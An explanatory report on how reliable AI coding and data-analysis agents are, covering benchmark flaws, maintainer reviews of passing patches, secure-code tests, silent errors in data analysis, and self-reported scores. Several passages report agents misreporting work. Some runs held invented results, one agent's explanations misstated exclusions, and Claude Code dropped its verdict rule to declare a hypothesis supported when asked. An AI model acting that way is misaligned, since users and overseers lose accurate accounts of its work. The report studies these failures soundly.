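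OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. This time it also looked for tests that were too lenient. Human reviewers chose "low-coverage tests", which can let an incomplete fix pass, as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks. OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

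### When maintainers review code that passes

Only a reviewer would object to the `LOG_WARNING()` patch. Its fault does not show in the program's behaviour, so better tests would not catch it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice had people review code that automated tests had already scored.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found that all 15 needed more work before they could be added to a project's code. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one did not correctly do what the task asked. Four submissions are too few to estimate how often passing code has these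 problems, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) corrected both weaknesses. A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a change. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

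The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them were already part of the project. METR's averages imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided the AI models' results by 68%, which gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 55%. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing AI patches were unfit to merge.

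That adjusted figure is uncertain because the 68% rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches. That rate has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR did not include in its error bars. The adjusted rate for AI patches would be about 68% if the true human rate were 55%, and about 46% if it were 81%. The conclusion that many passing patches would fail review holds throughout this range.

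The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Code quality was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than for the Anthropic models. Few of the rejected patches seem to have been close to acceptance. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

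METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in its earlier study, and this favoured the AI patches. Other choices put the AI patches at a disadvantage. Maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks, and they might have recognised a human patch from years before. More importantly, people had usually revised the human patches in response to comments before the projects merged them, while the models had one attempt.

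#### Newer models

The most recent model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well over a year old. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench has tested newer ones, using an AI judge and rubrics instead of maintainers to assess whether working code is also well made. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports both rates, from which the last column follows:

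| Model, early July 2026 | Solution works | Works and is well made | Well-made share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when the code only has to work, but last when it must also be well made. A team that chose it for its test results could end up with more code to clean up. But the quality ranking depends heavily on the judge and the rubrics. Three weeks later, after Snorkel AI (2026) had revised the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% on the stricter measure, only 5.2 points behind the three models tied for first place, which included Fable 5. GPT-5.5 may also have run at a different reasoning setting, so the revision may not explain the whole rise.

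### Working code and secure code

A maintainer who reads a patch may notice clumsy code at once but miss a security hole. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) scores whether code works separately from whether it is secure. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Alibaba, started with 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each one and asked agents to write it again at three scales: a function, whole files, or a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether a known attack on it succeeds.

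Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%.

One task was to rebuild a feature that imports data from uploaded files. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines and tested them with 33 checks of its own. The result passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests. Kimi had used the default settings of a common file-reading library, which allow the contents of an uploaded file to determine what kinds of object the program creates. An attacker can exploit this to run commands. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe setting and passed all the tests.

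Wu and colleagues then ran four of the agents again with one extra sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

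The reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure solutions with almost no loss of working code, so part of the problem was that the model hadn't been asked for secure code. But close to half of its working solutions were still open to attack. The reminder did little for flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data the program should withhold from a user. Agents did best on memory errors, which can be prevented by a check that careful programmers include anyway.

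These rates do not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure, because every task comes from a place where a human programmer had already made a serious mistake. For most tasks, the researchers also favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. The comparison lacks a human baseline. However, code can pass the security tests and still have a vulnerability they do not cover. Alibaba's Qwen, one of the tested models, also helped write the tests and instructions, though it finished in the middle of the group.

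The agents attempted each task once, but the three scales give some idea of how robust the agents are. The best agent wrote secure, working code at all three scales for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. Avoiding a flaw in a single function was therefore weak evidence that an agent would avoid the same flaw when it wrote the whole file. Different agents also avoided different flaws, so asking a second model to review the first one's code might catch some holes, but all six agents failed on 56% of the tasks.

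### Whether agents can fix rejected code

METR points out that the models it tested had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. A human programmer fixes the problems that reviewers find and resubmits the patch, and an agent can do the same. If the agent's revised patches are usually accepted, a rejection at first submission is a poor measure of how useful it is.

METR's 2025 study gives this reply some support. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing submissions fit to merge, while the original programmers had taken about 1.3 hours per task. A patch that nobody would accept unchanged may therefore still save most of an hour, although the estimate is rough and time spent finding the faults would reduce the saving.

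Experiments on revision are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in which the requirements grew in stages and the agent received reports of its errors. The strongest model completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all the models, agents recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrective revisions. They often repaired only part of a fault or broke something that had worked. The 15.4% figure includes weaker models, so the best may recover more often.

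*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found that most agents scored 22 to 40 points lower when they had to keep building on their own earlier code than when each round started from a correct version. The stronger agents failed mostly on corrections and on keeping old features working, which a reviewer's comments usually call for.

Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests written by AI agents. In 79.1%, the researchers saw no round of feedback and no changes by a reviewer. Feedback led to revisions in 7.7%, and reviewers made changes themselves in another 7.7%. These figures may understate how much revision took place, because a programmer may have sent the agent back several times before opening the pull request. A sample of merged requests also cannot show how many rejected ones would have been merged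 after revision.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found no clear link between the number of revisions to a pull request and whether it was merged, after accounting for how much attention reviewers gave it. Pull requests that received attention were merged much more often. Reviewers probably spend their time on changes that already look promising, so this does not show that feedback gets poor ones merged.

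Agents' work also does worse than people's where revision is possible. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 pull requests by agents with 953 by people in the same projects, all meant to make software faster. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged almost all the approved requests from both groups. However, requests can fail for reasons other than the quality of the code. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises earlier research, common reasons include reviewers abandoning a request and changes duplicating someone else's work, as well as failed tests.

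Each extra round of review also takes a reviewer's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The added time is modest for one patch, but an agent can submit far more patches than a person.

### How far tests predict acceptance

A failed test predicts rejection better than a passed test predicts acceptance. METR showed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, to maintainers, who found a valid patch for only one issue. However, METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit shows that the pattern does not hold everywhere, since the tests often rejected correct work on the hardest tasks.

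How likely a passing patch is to be judged well made depends on the model and the reviewer. Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on 90 of 100 tasks. If the shares of solutions judged well made in early July carried over, about 57 of the 90 solutions would satisfy a demanding reviewer if Claude Fable 5 had written them, and about 25 if GPT-5.5 had. A software team can narrow this range by mixing a few dozen of the agent's passing patches with some written by colleagues and having its own maintainers review them without knowing who wrote each one. The team should test security separately, because a reviewer's approval does not show that anyone has tried to attack the code.

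## Audits of AI in data science

An analyst rarely knows the correct revenue figure in advance, so she usually can't test her result the way a programmer tests a date function against the date it should return. A wrong analysis often runs without an error message and returns a plausible number, so nothing prompts anyone to look for the mistake.

Suppose the law firm's client wants to buy an online shop and asks an AI agent for the shop's revenue by region. One table holds 1,000 orders of $50 each, and another holds the customers' addresses. The agent joins the tables, attaching the matching address to each order. But 100 of the orders belong to customers with two address records, so each of those orders appears twice. The joined table has 1,100 rows, and the agent reports total revenue of $55,000 instead of $50,000.

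The average order is still $50, so checking the average would not reveal the error. Counting the rows before and after the join would reveal it, as would adding up the orders table on its own.

### Silent errors

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent errors" for wrong results that look normal. They examined DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 had returned a silent error. In one of their examples, an agent had to place two top-five lists side by side, but it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In another case, an agent lost a whole year of data because its join kept only the rows that had a match in both tables.

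| Silent error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated rows | An order counts twice because the customer has two addresses | Compare row counts and totals before and after each join |
| Wrong denominator | A refund rate leaves out orders that customers have not yet received | Write down what the rate divides by, and compare that count with an independent total |
| Leakage from the outcome | A model predicts which customers will leave, using the date they closed their accounts | Check that each predictor was known before the outcome, and distrust near-perfect accuracy |
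| Unreported choices about missing data | The agent drops every customer whose age is blank | Count the records lost at each step, and repeat the analysis with another reasonable choice |

Leakage is easy to miss because the usual safeguard of testing the model on unseen data doesn't catch it. The test data also contain the closing dates, so the model looks excellent until someone applies it to current customers, who have none.

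*DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, describes an agent that left out two required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which invalidated everything it did afterwards. Checking the record count against an independent total would have exposed the error.

An AI agent can badly distort an average if it mistakes a missing-data code for a real value. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that recorded "no answer" on household income as 999,996. If 1% of respondents gave no answer and the rest earned $40,000, an agent that treated 999,996 as an income would report an average of about $49,600.

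Software can catch some of these errors. Yan and colleagues built a system, RADAR, that rejects certain suspicious operations, such as a join with no matching condition. With the same underlying model, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Among the answers the agents delivered, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in selecting data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has multiplied the rows, but someone has to understand the question to see that the agent has analysed the wrong orders.

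### Benchmarks with realistic files

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) draws 450 tasks from analysts' work at the payments company Adyen. The agent receives more than 100,000 anonymised transactions and manuals that explain the fees, and a program compares its answer with a key. In early 2025 the best model got 14.55% of the hard tasks right. RADAR has since reached 47.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and might do better with a stronger model.

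The 378 hard tasks in Adyen and Hugging Face's DABStep benchmark are variations on only 23 questions, with different months or merchants. If an agent handles every version of a question the same way, its score depends on only 23 independent cases. The *DABStep Leaderboard* has also stopped validating new entries because a second version of the benchmark is due. Developers can still post scores to an unvalidated list, so a buyer who sees a high recent score there should ask how the agent achieved it.

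In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies that were building data agents, then reproduced the data problems the companies described by splitting public datasets across several databases and deliberately corrupting them. For example, a contract's value might be "1.5M" in one row and "one million five hundred thousand dollars" in the next.

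Three agents tried each of the 104 questions five times. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, was right on 57% of tries and at least once in five tries on 70% of questions, with each dataset weighted equally. The 13-point gain from repeated tries is of little use to an analyst, who usually has no test to show which of the five answers is right.

The agents mostly found the right data but planned or carried out the calculation wrongly. One searched for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". Another averaged the books' average ratings when it should have averaged all the individual ratings. If one book has a single five-star rating and another has 99 three-star ratings, averaging the two books' averages gives 4, while averaging all 100 ratings gives about 3.

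*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the 410 tasks of the KDD Cup 2026, a data-analysis competition. A task may require a rule from a video, benchmark figures from a long PDF and prices from a database. The best combination of model and software completed 66.34% of the tasks. When only the software around the model changed, accuracy varied by 15.36 points.

The two benchmarks score answers differently. DataSpace fails a table with one missing or extra row, while Ma and colleagues' scripts accept any response that contains the correct answer, even if it also contains wrong information. An agent that reported both $50,000 and $55,000 could pass their test when only one figure was correct.

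Models can also answer some benchmark questions without the files supplied with them. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three benchmarks with the files withheld. Performance fell by 86.8% on one benchmark but by only 44.4% and 40.5% on the other two, because models could often guess or remember the answers. The researchers then dropped every question that at least three of five models could answer without the data. An organisation can run the same check on its own test questions in an afternoon.

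### Answer keys with the same mistakes

People who write answer keys also make silent errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audited two benchmarks that test how well a system turns a question into a database query. With help from an AI reviewer, experts found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD and 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow.

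These figures include ambiguous questions, so they overstate how often the key itself was wrong. A better guide is a random sample of 100 BIRD questions that the researchers corrected, 41 of which needed a new query. Some keys treated "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten. Four keys in Spider 2.0-Snow contained the online shop's error of failing to remove duplicated rows.

An agent gains from an error in the answer key if it makes the same mistake. On two BIRD questions, both the key and the agent SFT CodeS-15B failed to remove duplicates before counting, so the agent's wrong answers were scored as correct. Another agent, CHESS, had lost marks for correct answers. After the errors were corrected, its accuracy on the sample rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place among 16 agents to a tie for first. The rank correlation between the original and corrected rankings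 was only 0.32.

Ma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by calculating their answers from the clean data before corrupting it. A firm that builds its own test can do the same.

### The same data, analysed many times

Competent analysts can disagree even with clean data and a clear question. In one study, 29 human teams used the same records to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

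In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyze three datasets over 4,946 runs. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate so that agents would not disagree just because they had measured different things. The agents still often reached opposite conclusions. An AI auditor with access to the full record of each run rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but the results of the remaining runs also disagreed. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the rejection rate is probably out of date.

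In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about trading in a US stock fund, following a study in which 164 human teams tested hypotheses about market quality. They traced the agents' disagreements to particular choices. The agents disagreed over the same kinds of choices as people but tried a narrower range of methods.

The clearest case is trading volume. The middle half of the agents' estimates of its annual change spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent counted shares or dollars explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of estimates spanned no more than 0.25 points. Both choices give correct answers to different questions. If a fund's price doubles while the number of shares traded stays the same, its dollar volume doubles but its share volume does not change.

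Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced disagreement among the agents. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a great deal, largely because they imitated those reports. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on data that 73 human teams had used to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and in all three groups most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose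 from 10% to 90%.

#### Prior beliefs

Findings differ on whether giving an agent an opinion changes its estimates. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, an anti-immigration viewpoint changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used the same immigration question and found that agents with opposing views produced opposing estimates. The gap between their estimates was 72% as large as the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views.

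The studies' designs may explain the difference. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and choose one to report. Agents with opposing views started with nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they searched, and the gap widened when they chose a result that suited their view. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents could report many estimates, so they had less need to choose among them. The two studies also used different AI models.

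### Unreliability or a difference in method

Whether to count this variation as unreliability depends on what causes it. An agent that measures volume in dollars, says so and explains why has made a legitimate choice. If it uses dollars on Monday and shares on Tuesday without saying so, the service is unreliable even though each analysis is defensible, because a client who compares the two reports will see a change in the market that never happened.

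One way to separate the two is to fix the method and run the analysis again. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team, the new estimates clustered around that team's result. Any large spread that remains comes from errors or unrecorded choices. Alizadeh and colleagues found several unrecorded choices when agents tried to reproduce a published study. Both agents matched every figure once they had the study's original code. Without it, they had to guess how the study had handled the 999,996 code and three other details, and their samples varied by up to about 1,000 people.

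In a different test, Miao and colleagues scrambled the immigration data so that no real relationship remained. Agents with opposing views still reported different effects, though the gap was less than half as large as with the original data. That difference can't reflect two valid readings of the evidence, because there was no effect to find. A verdict is also unreliable if it changes while the estimates stay the same.

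The comparison with people is limited because the human studies measured how much teams differ from one another, while a firm that uses a single AI product needs to know how much that product's conclusions vary from run to run. It can measure this outcome consistency by running the same analysis ten times and comparing the conclusions. It should also record the method each time, because ten matching conclusions may all depend on the same questionable choice.

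### What an expert audit inspects

A reviewer who sees only the final report will miss much of this. Miao and colleagues gave statistically trained reviewers summaries with about as much detail as a published paper. For 31 of 40 analyses, most reviewers found no major error, although the analyses supported opposing conclusions. The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

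An auditor starts with the code. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns that trial accounts may be listed as excluded in an agent's explanation when its query includes them. The auditor should rerun the code on the original files and confirm that it produces the reported figure.

The auditor next checks how the model handled the data. For the online shop, the auditor would check the number of orders and their total value after every step and find the extra 100 rows at the join. Some errors require checking individual values. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested how well models prepare survey data. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well-formed, but a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed errors. An auditor who lacks a correct version can prepare a few dozen records by hand and compare them with the model's output.

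The auditor then lists the assumptions and changes them one at a time. Gao and Xiao automated this for ten published studies. One agent listed the possible choices, a second discarded invalid ones, a third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviewed the work. This cost tens of dollars per study. Effects usually kept their direction but often lost their statistical significance. Half of the published studies contained claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

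Miao and colleagues suggest measuring how extreme a result is among all those that reasonable analyses could have produced. They estimate that 13.5% of the human immigration analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. This excess could be a sign of selective reporting. But if agents explore fewer methods than people, as Gao and Xiao found, an honest but unusual human analysis will also look extreme.

Finally, the auditor compares the written claim with the evidence, because a correct calculation can still lead to a wrong claim. In one set of hospital data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, probably because doctors treated them sooner and more aggressively. An agent could draw the false and dangerous conclusion that asthma protects people with pneumonia. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for scientific analysis, assesses the code and the claims as well as the final score.

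### Planting errors on purpose

An audit finds the errors in one analysis. A tester can check whether an agent notices bad data in general by planting errors and seeing how it responds. *SleuthBench* (2026) inserts data-quality problems and hidden patterns into tables, including an asthma example taken from that hospital data. The inserted patterns are new, so an agent that remembers a well-known dataset still has to analyze the data to find them.

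Ma and colleagues' experiment shows why the tester should not warn the agent about flaws in the data. They corrupted the contract numbers that linked tables of US government spending. When the agents received a hint about the corruption, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its tools 53.5 times per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.9 times. Without the hint, those figures fell to 39.4 and 22.7, and the agents never discovered the corruption and gave wrong answers. Hints can also cause errors. An agent found the right answer to a question about sales data, then rejected it because of a hint that applied to other questions.

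*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) covers a related danger, in which the data are sound but a tool returns an outdated summary or converts units wrongly. An agent can catch the error by going back to the data. The paper also shows that testers need to check their own work. When the researchers recalculated their 60 numerical test items, they found seven values outside the permitted margin, two overlooked ties and two ambiguous questions.

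For the online shop, the client's analyst could take order data with a known total and make 30 copies, each with one planted error, such as duplicate addresses or a month of sales entered in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The analyst would record whether the agent reported each error, corrected it without saying so, or returned a wrong figure. Several untouched copies would show how often the agent raises false alarms. Even if the agent handled all 30 errors correctly and the errors were independent, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. The test would not show how often such errors occur in the shop's real data, so the analyst would still have to count the rows.

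## Whether self-reported ratings establish reliability

Buyers mostly see self-reported evidence, such as developers' scores for their own models, users' ratings of the tools they work with, and models' confidence estimates. This evidence is faster to collect than test results. Planting errors in 30 copies of a dataset to test an agent could take an analyst a day, while asking her colleagues how well the agent has been working takes a minute.

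The argument from such a self-reported rating to reliability needs three premises:

1. The rater can tell success from failure.
2. The rater has no stake in the rating, or corrects for it.
3. The rating covers the cases that matter to the buyer.

Even honest, competent raters can fall short on the first premise. Suppose the contract assistant reviews 400 contracts in a month and overlooks a clause in 20 of them. The firm's lawyers reread 40 of the contracts, chosen at random, and find two of the misses. They remember two errors in 400 contracts, or 0.5%, when the real rate is 5%. Dividing the two misses by the 40 reread contracts would give the right rate, but a lawyer rating the tool out of five at the end of the month is unlikely to do that calculation.

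### Developers' scores for their own models

Developers usually satisfy the first premise, because most benchmarks come with an answer key. The second is harder for them to satisfy because they sell the models. An outsider can check for exaggeration by rerunning the benchmark.

Epoch AI reran eight models on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions on which its results came within three percentage points of the developers' own. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each rerun had a standard error of 2 to 3.2 points, so a test on one model would usually miss an exaggeration of three points. Pooling the models gives a more precise estimate. Seven of the eight developers had published their own score, and six of those scores were higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the seven published scores were 1.1 points higher, with a margin of error of about two points if the errors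 were independent. These developers might have exaggerated slightly, but not by much.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by the research fellow Sam Donahue, found a larger gap. In 194 pairs of scores for the same model on the same benchmark, developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher than outsiders' scores. This result calls for caution because a language model did much of the matching. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, an audit of the method found 27 problems, including bias in how the project selected versions of a model. If a developer reports a score for long reasoning and an outsider tests the same model with short reasoning, the difference looks like exaggeration. The same page also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is inconsistent with an average of 5.0.

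#### Why honest scores differ

Two honest testers can get different scores for the same model. In 2024, Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts.

Tools and the surrounding software can greatly affect a model's benchmark score. The Decoder reports that changing only the software that controls the agent moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. Reasoning effort can have an even larger effect, as it did for Gemini 4 Carbon in *Humanity's First Exam*. Prompt wording may have a smaller effect. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one of OpenAI's open models, the model's GPQA Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

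Running each question several times can also raise a score without improving the model. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent across tries. If the developer runs each question five times and submits the most common answer, at least three of the five will be right about 84% of the time. The developer can fairly report 84% if it states the method, but a lawyer who asks once has a 70% chance of getting a correct answer.

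Buyers rarely get the details they need to judge self-reported scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101,843 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Developers were also worse than outsiders at documenting their settings.

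Developers' comparisons with rivals have a similar weakness. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Twenty-two of them copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, and only eight reran the rival models under one setup. Eight reports included some evaluation by a third party.

#### The same questions and new cases

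Rerunning the same questions can show whether a developer reported its score honestly, but it is much weaker evidence of reliability, because a model trained on leaked questions will score equally well for the developer and for an outsider. A rerun also can't show how many other results the developer left unpublished. Testing the third premise requires trying the system on new cases like the buyer's.

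Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported that the system had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

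In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the system on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the system raised alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

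Epic's figures may still have been accurate for the hospitals and the definition of sepsis it used. A different definition could explain part of the gap, and another hospital might get a better result than Michigan's. But a hospital that relied on the published AUC would have expected far better warnings than Michigan got. The legal research vendors who advertised nearly error-free answers also left buyers to find out how their products handled harder questions.

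### OpenAI's report on its own agents

Outsiders cannot rerun work that takes place inside a company, so they depend on the company for any account of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. Its main figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

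| Task | Period | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

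The breakdown by kind of task is the most useful part. A manager who saw only an average might give agents every kind of work, but the gap between 79% and 25% is a strong reason to start with monitoring. The 25% is also more credible than a flattering number would be, because OpenAI sells coding agents and gains little from admitting that they usually fail at something.

The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and this alone could produce a large increase. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks in March, the overall success rate is 30%. If it makes up half in October, the rate is 52%, even though the agents haven't improved. Dividing the tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because tasks of the same length can differ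 greatly in difficulty for an agent. OpenAI could remove it by applying March's mix of tasks to October's success rate for each type of task.

A person or a model also has to decide whether each task succeeded. In an earlier report in the series, from September, OpenAI used an AI classifier for this and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 45 fail and 15 are uncertain. The published rate would be 40 out of 85, or 47%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 55%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks succeeded. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

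Some kinds of task may be easier than others for any such classifier to judge. Users soon notice when serving code fails, but when an agent monitoring a training run reports no problems, its report looks the same whether the run was healthy or the agent missed a fault. The classifier could therefore overestimate the success rate for monitoring unless it has an independent record of what went wrong in each run.

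Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. These would not count as successes in the November figures. The November definition suits a manager who plans to leave agents unattended. A manager whose staff will guide the agents could reasonably expect more successes than the November figures show.

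OpenAI's report is therefore good evidence that its agents' usefulness varies by task, and weaker evidence of how fast they are improving. It does not establish the agents' error rate at another company, where researchers would delegate different work. The success rates also do not show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again, or how much harm its failures cause.

An outside reviewer with access to confidential data can check this kind of self-assessment without rerunning the work. Anthropic gave METR such access for a review of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

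According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, but they no longer depend on Anthropic's alone. Outside judgement matters because Claude generated some of the ratings used in an Anthropic index that puts the share of research and development work led by Claude at 26%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

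### Users' estimates of their own speed

Users have less to gain from a good rating than developers do, and they see the tool at work on real tasks. In a 2025 trial, METR tested whether users can judge a tool's effect. It recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

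According to AI Engineer's account of a talk by a METR researcher, the tasks came from the programmers' normal work and excluded only the very longest. When METR forbade AI, programmers could not use coding agents, chatbots or automatic code completion. Random assignment was important because programmers who choose when to use AI will probably choose tasks that suit it, which makes AI look faster than it would on their other work.

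Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI.

A programmer can easily misjudge how much time AI saves her. If she finishes a task in two hours with AI, she never finds out how long it would have taken without it. She can remember the tool writing 50 lines in a few seconds, while the time she spent correcting them may feel like ordinary work. METR could measure the difference only because it compared many tasks done with and without AI.

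#### The finding that lasts longer

The trial is better evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them than that AI slows them down. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time ran from 2% longer to 39% longer. Even if AI made the work take only 2% longer, the programmers' belief that it had saved them 20% was wrong by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) wrote soon afterwards that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers".

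The slowdown also depended on early-2025 tools, such as the code editor Cursor Pro, and on programmers who knew their projects well. Newer agents can do much more of a task unaided. Better tools could change the size or direction of the programmers' error, but programmers would still not know how long the task would have taken without AI. With only 16 participants, the trial cannot establish how far most users misjudge their speed, but it does show that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

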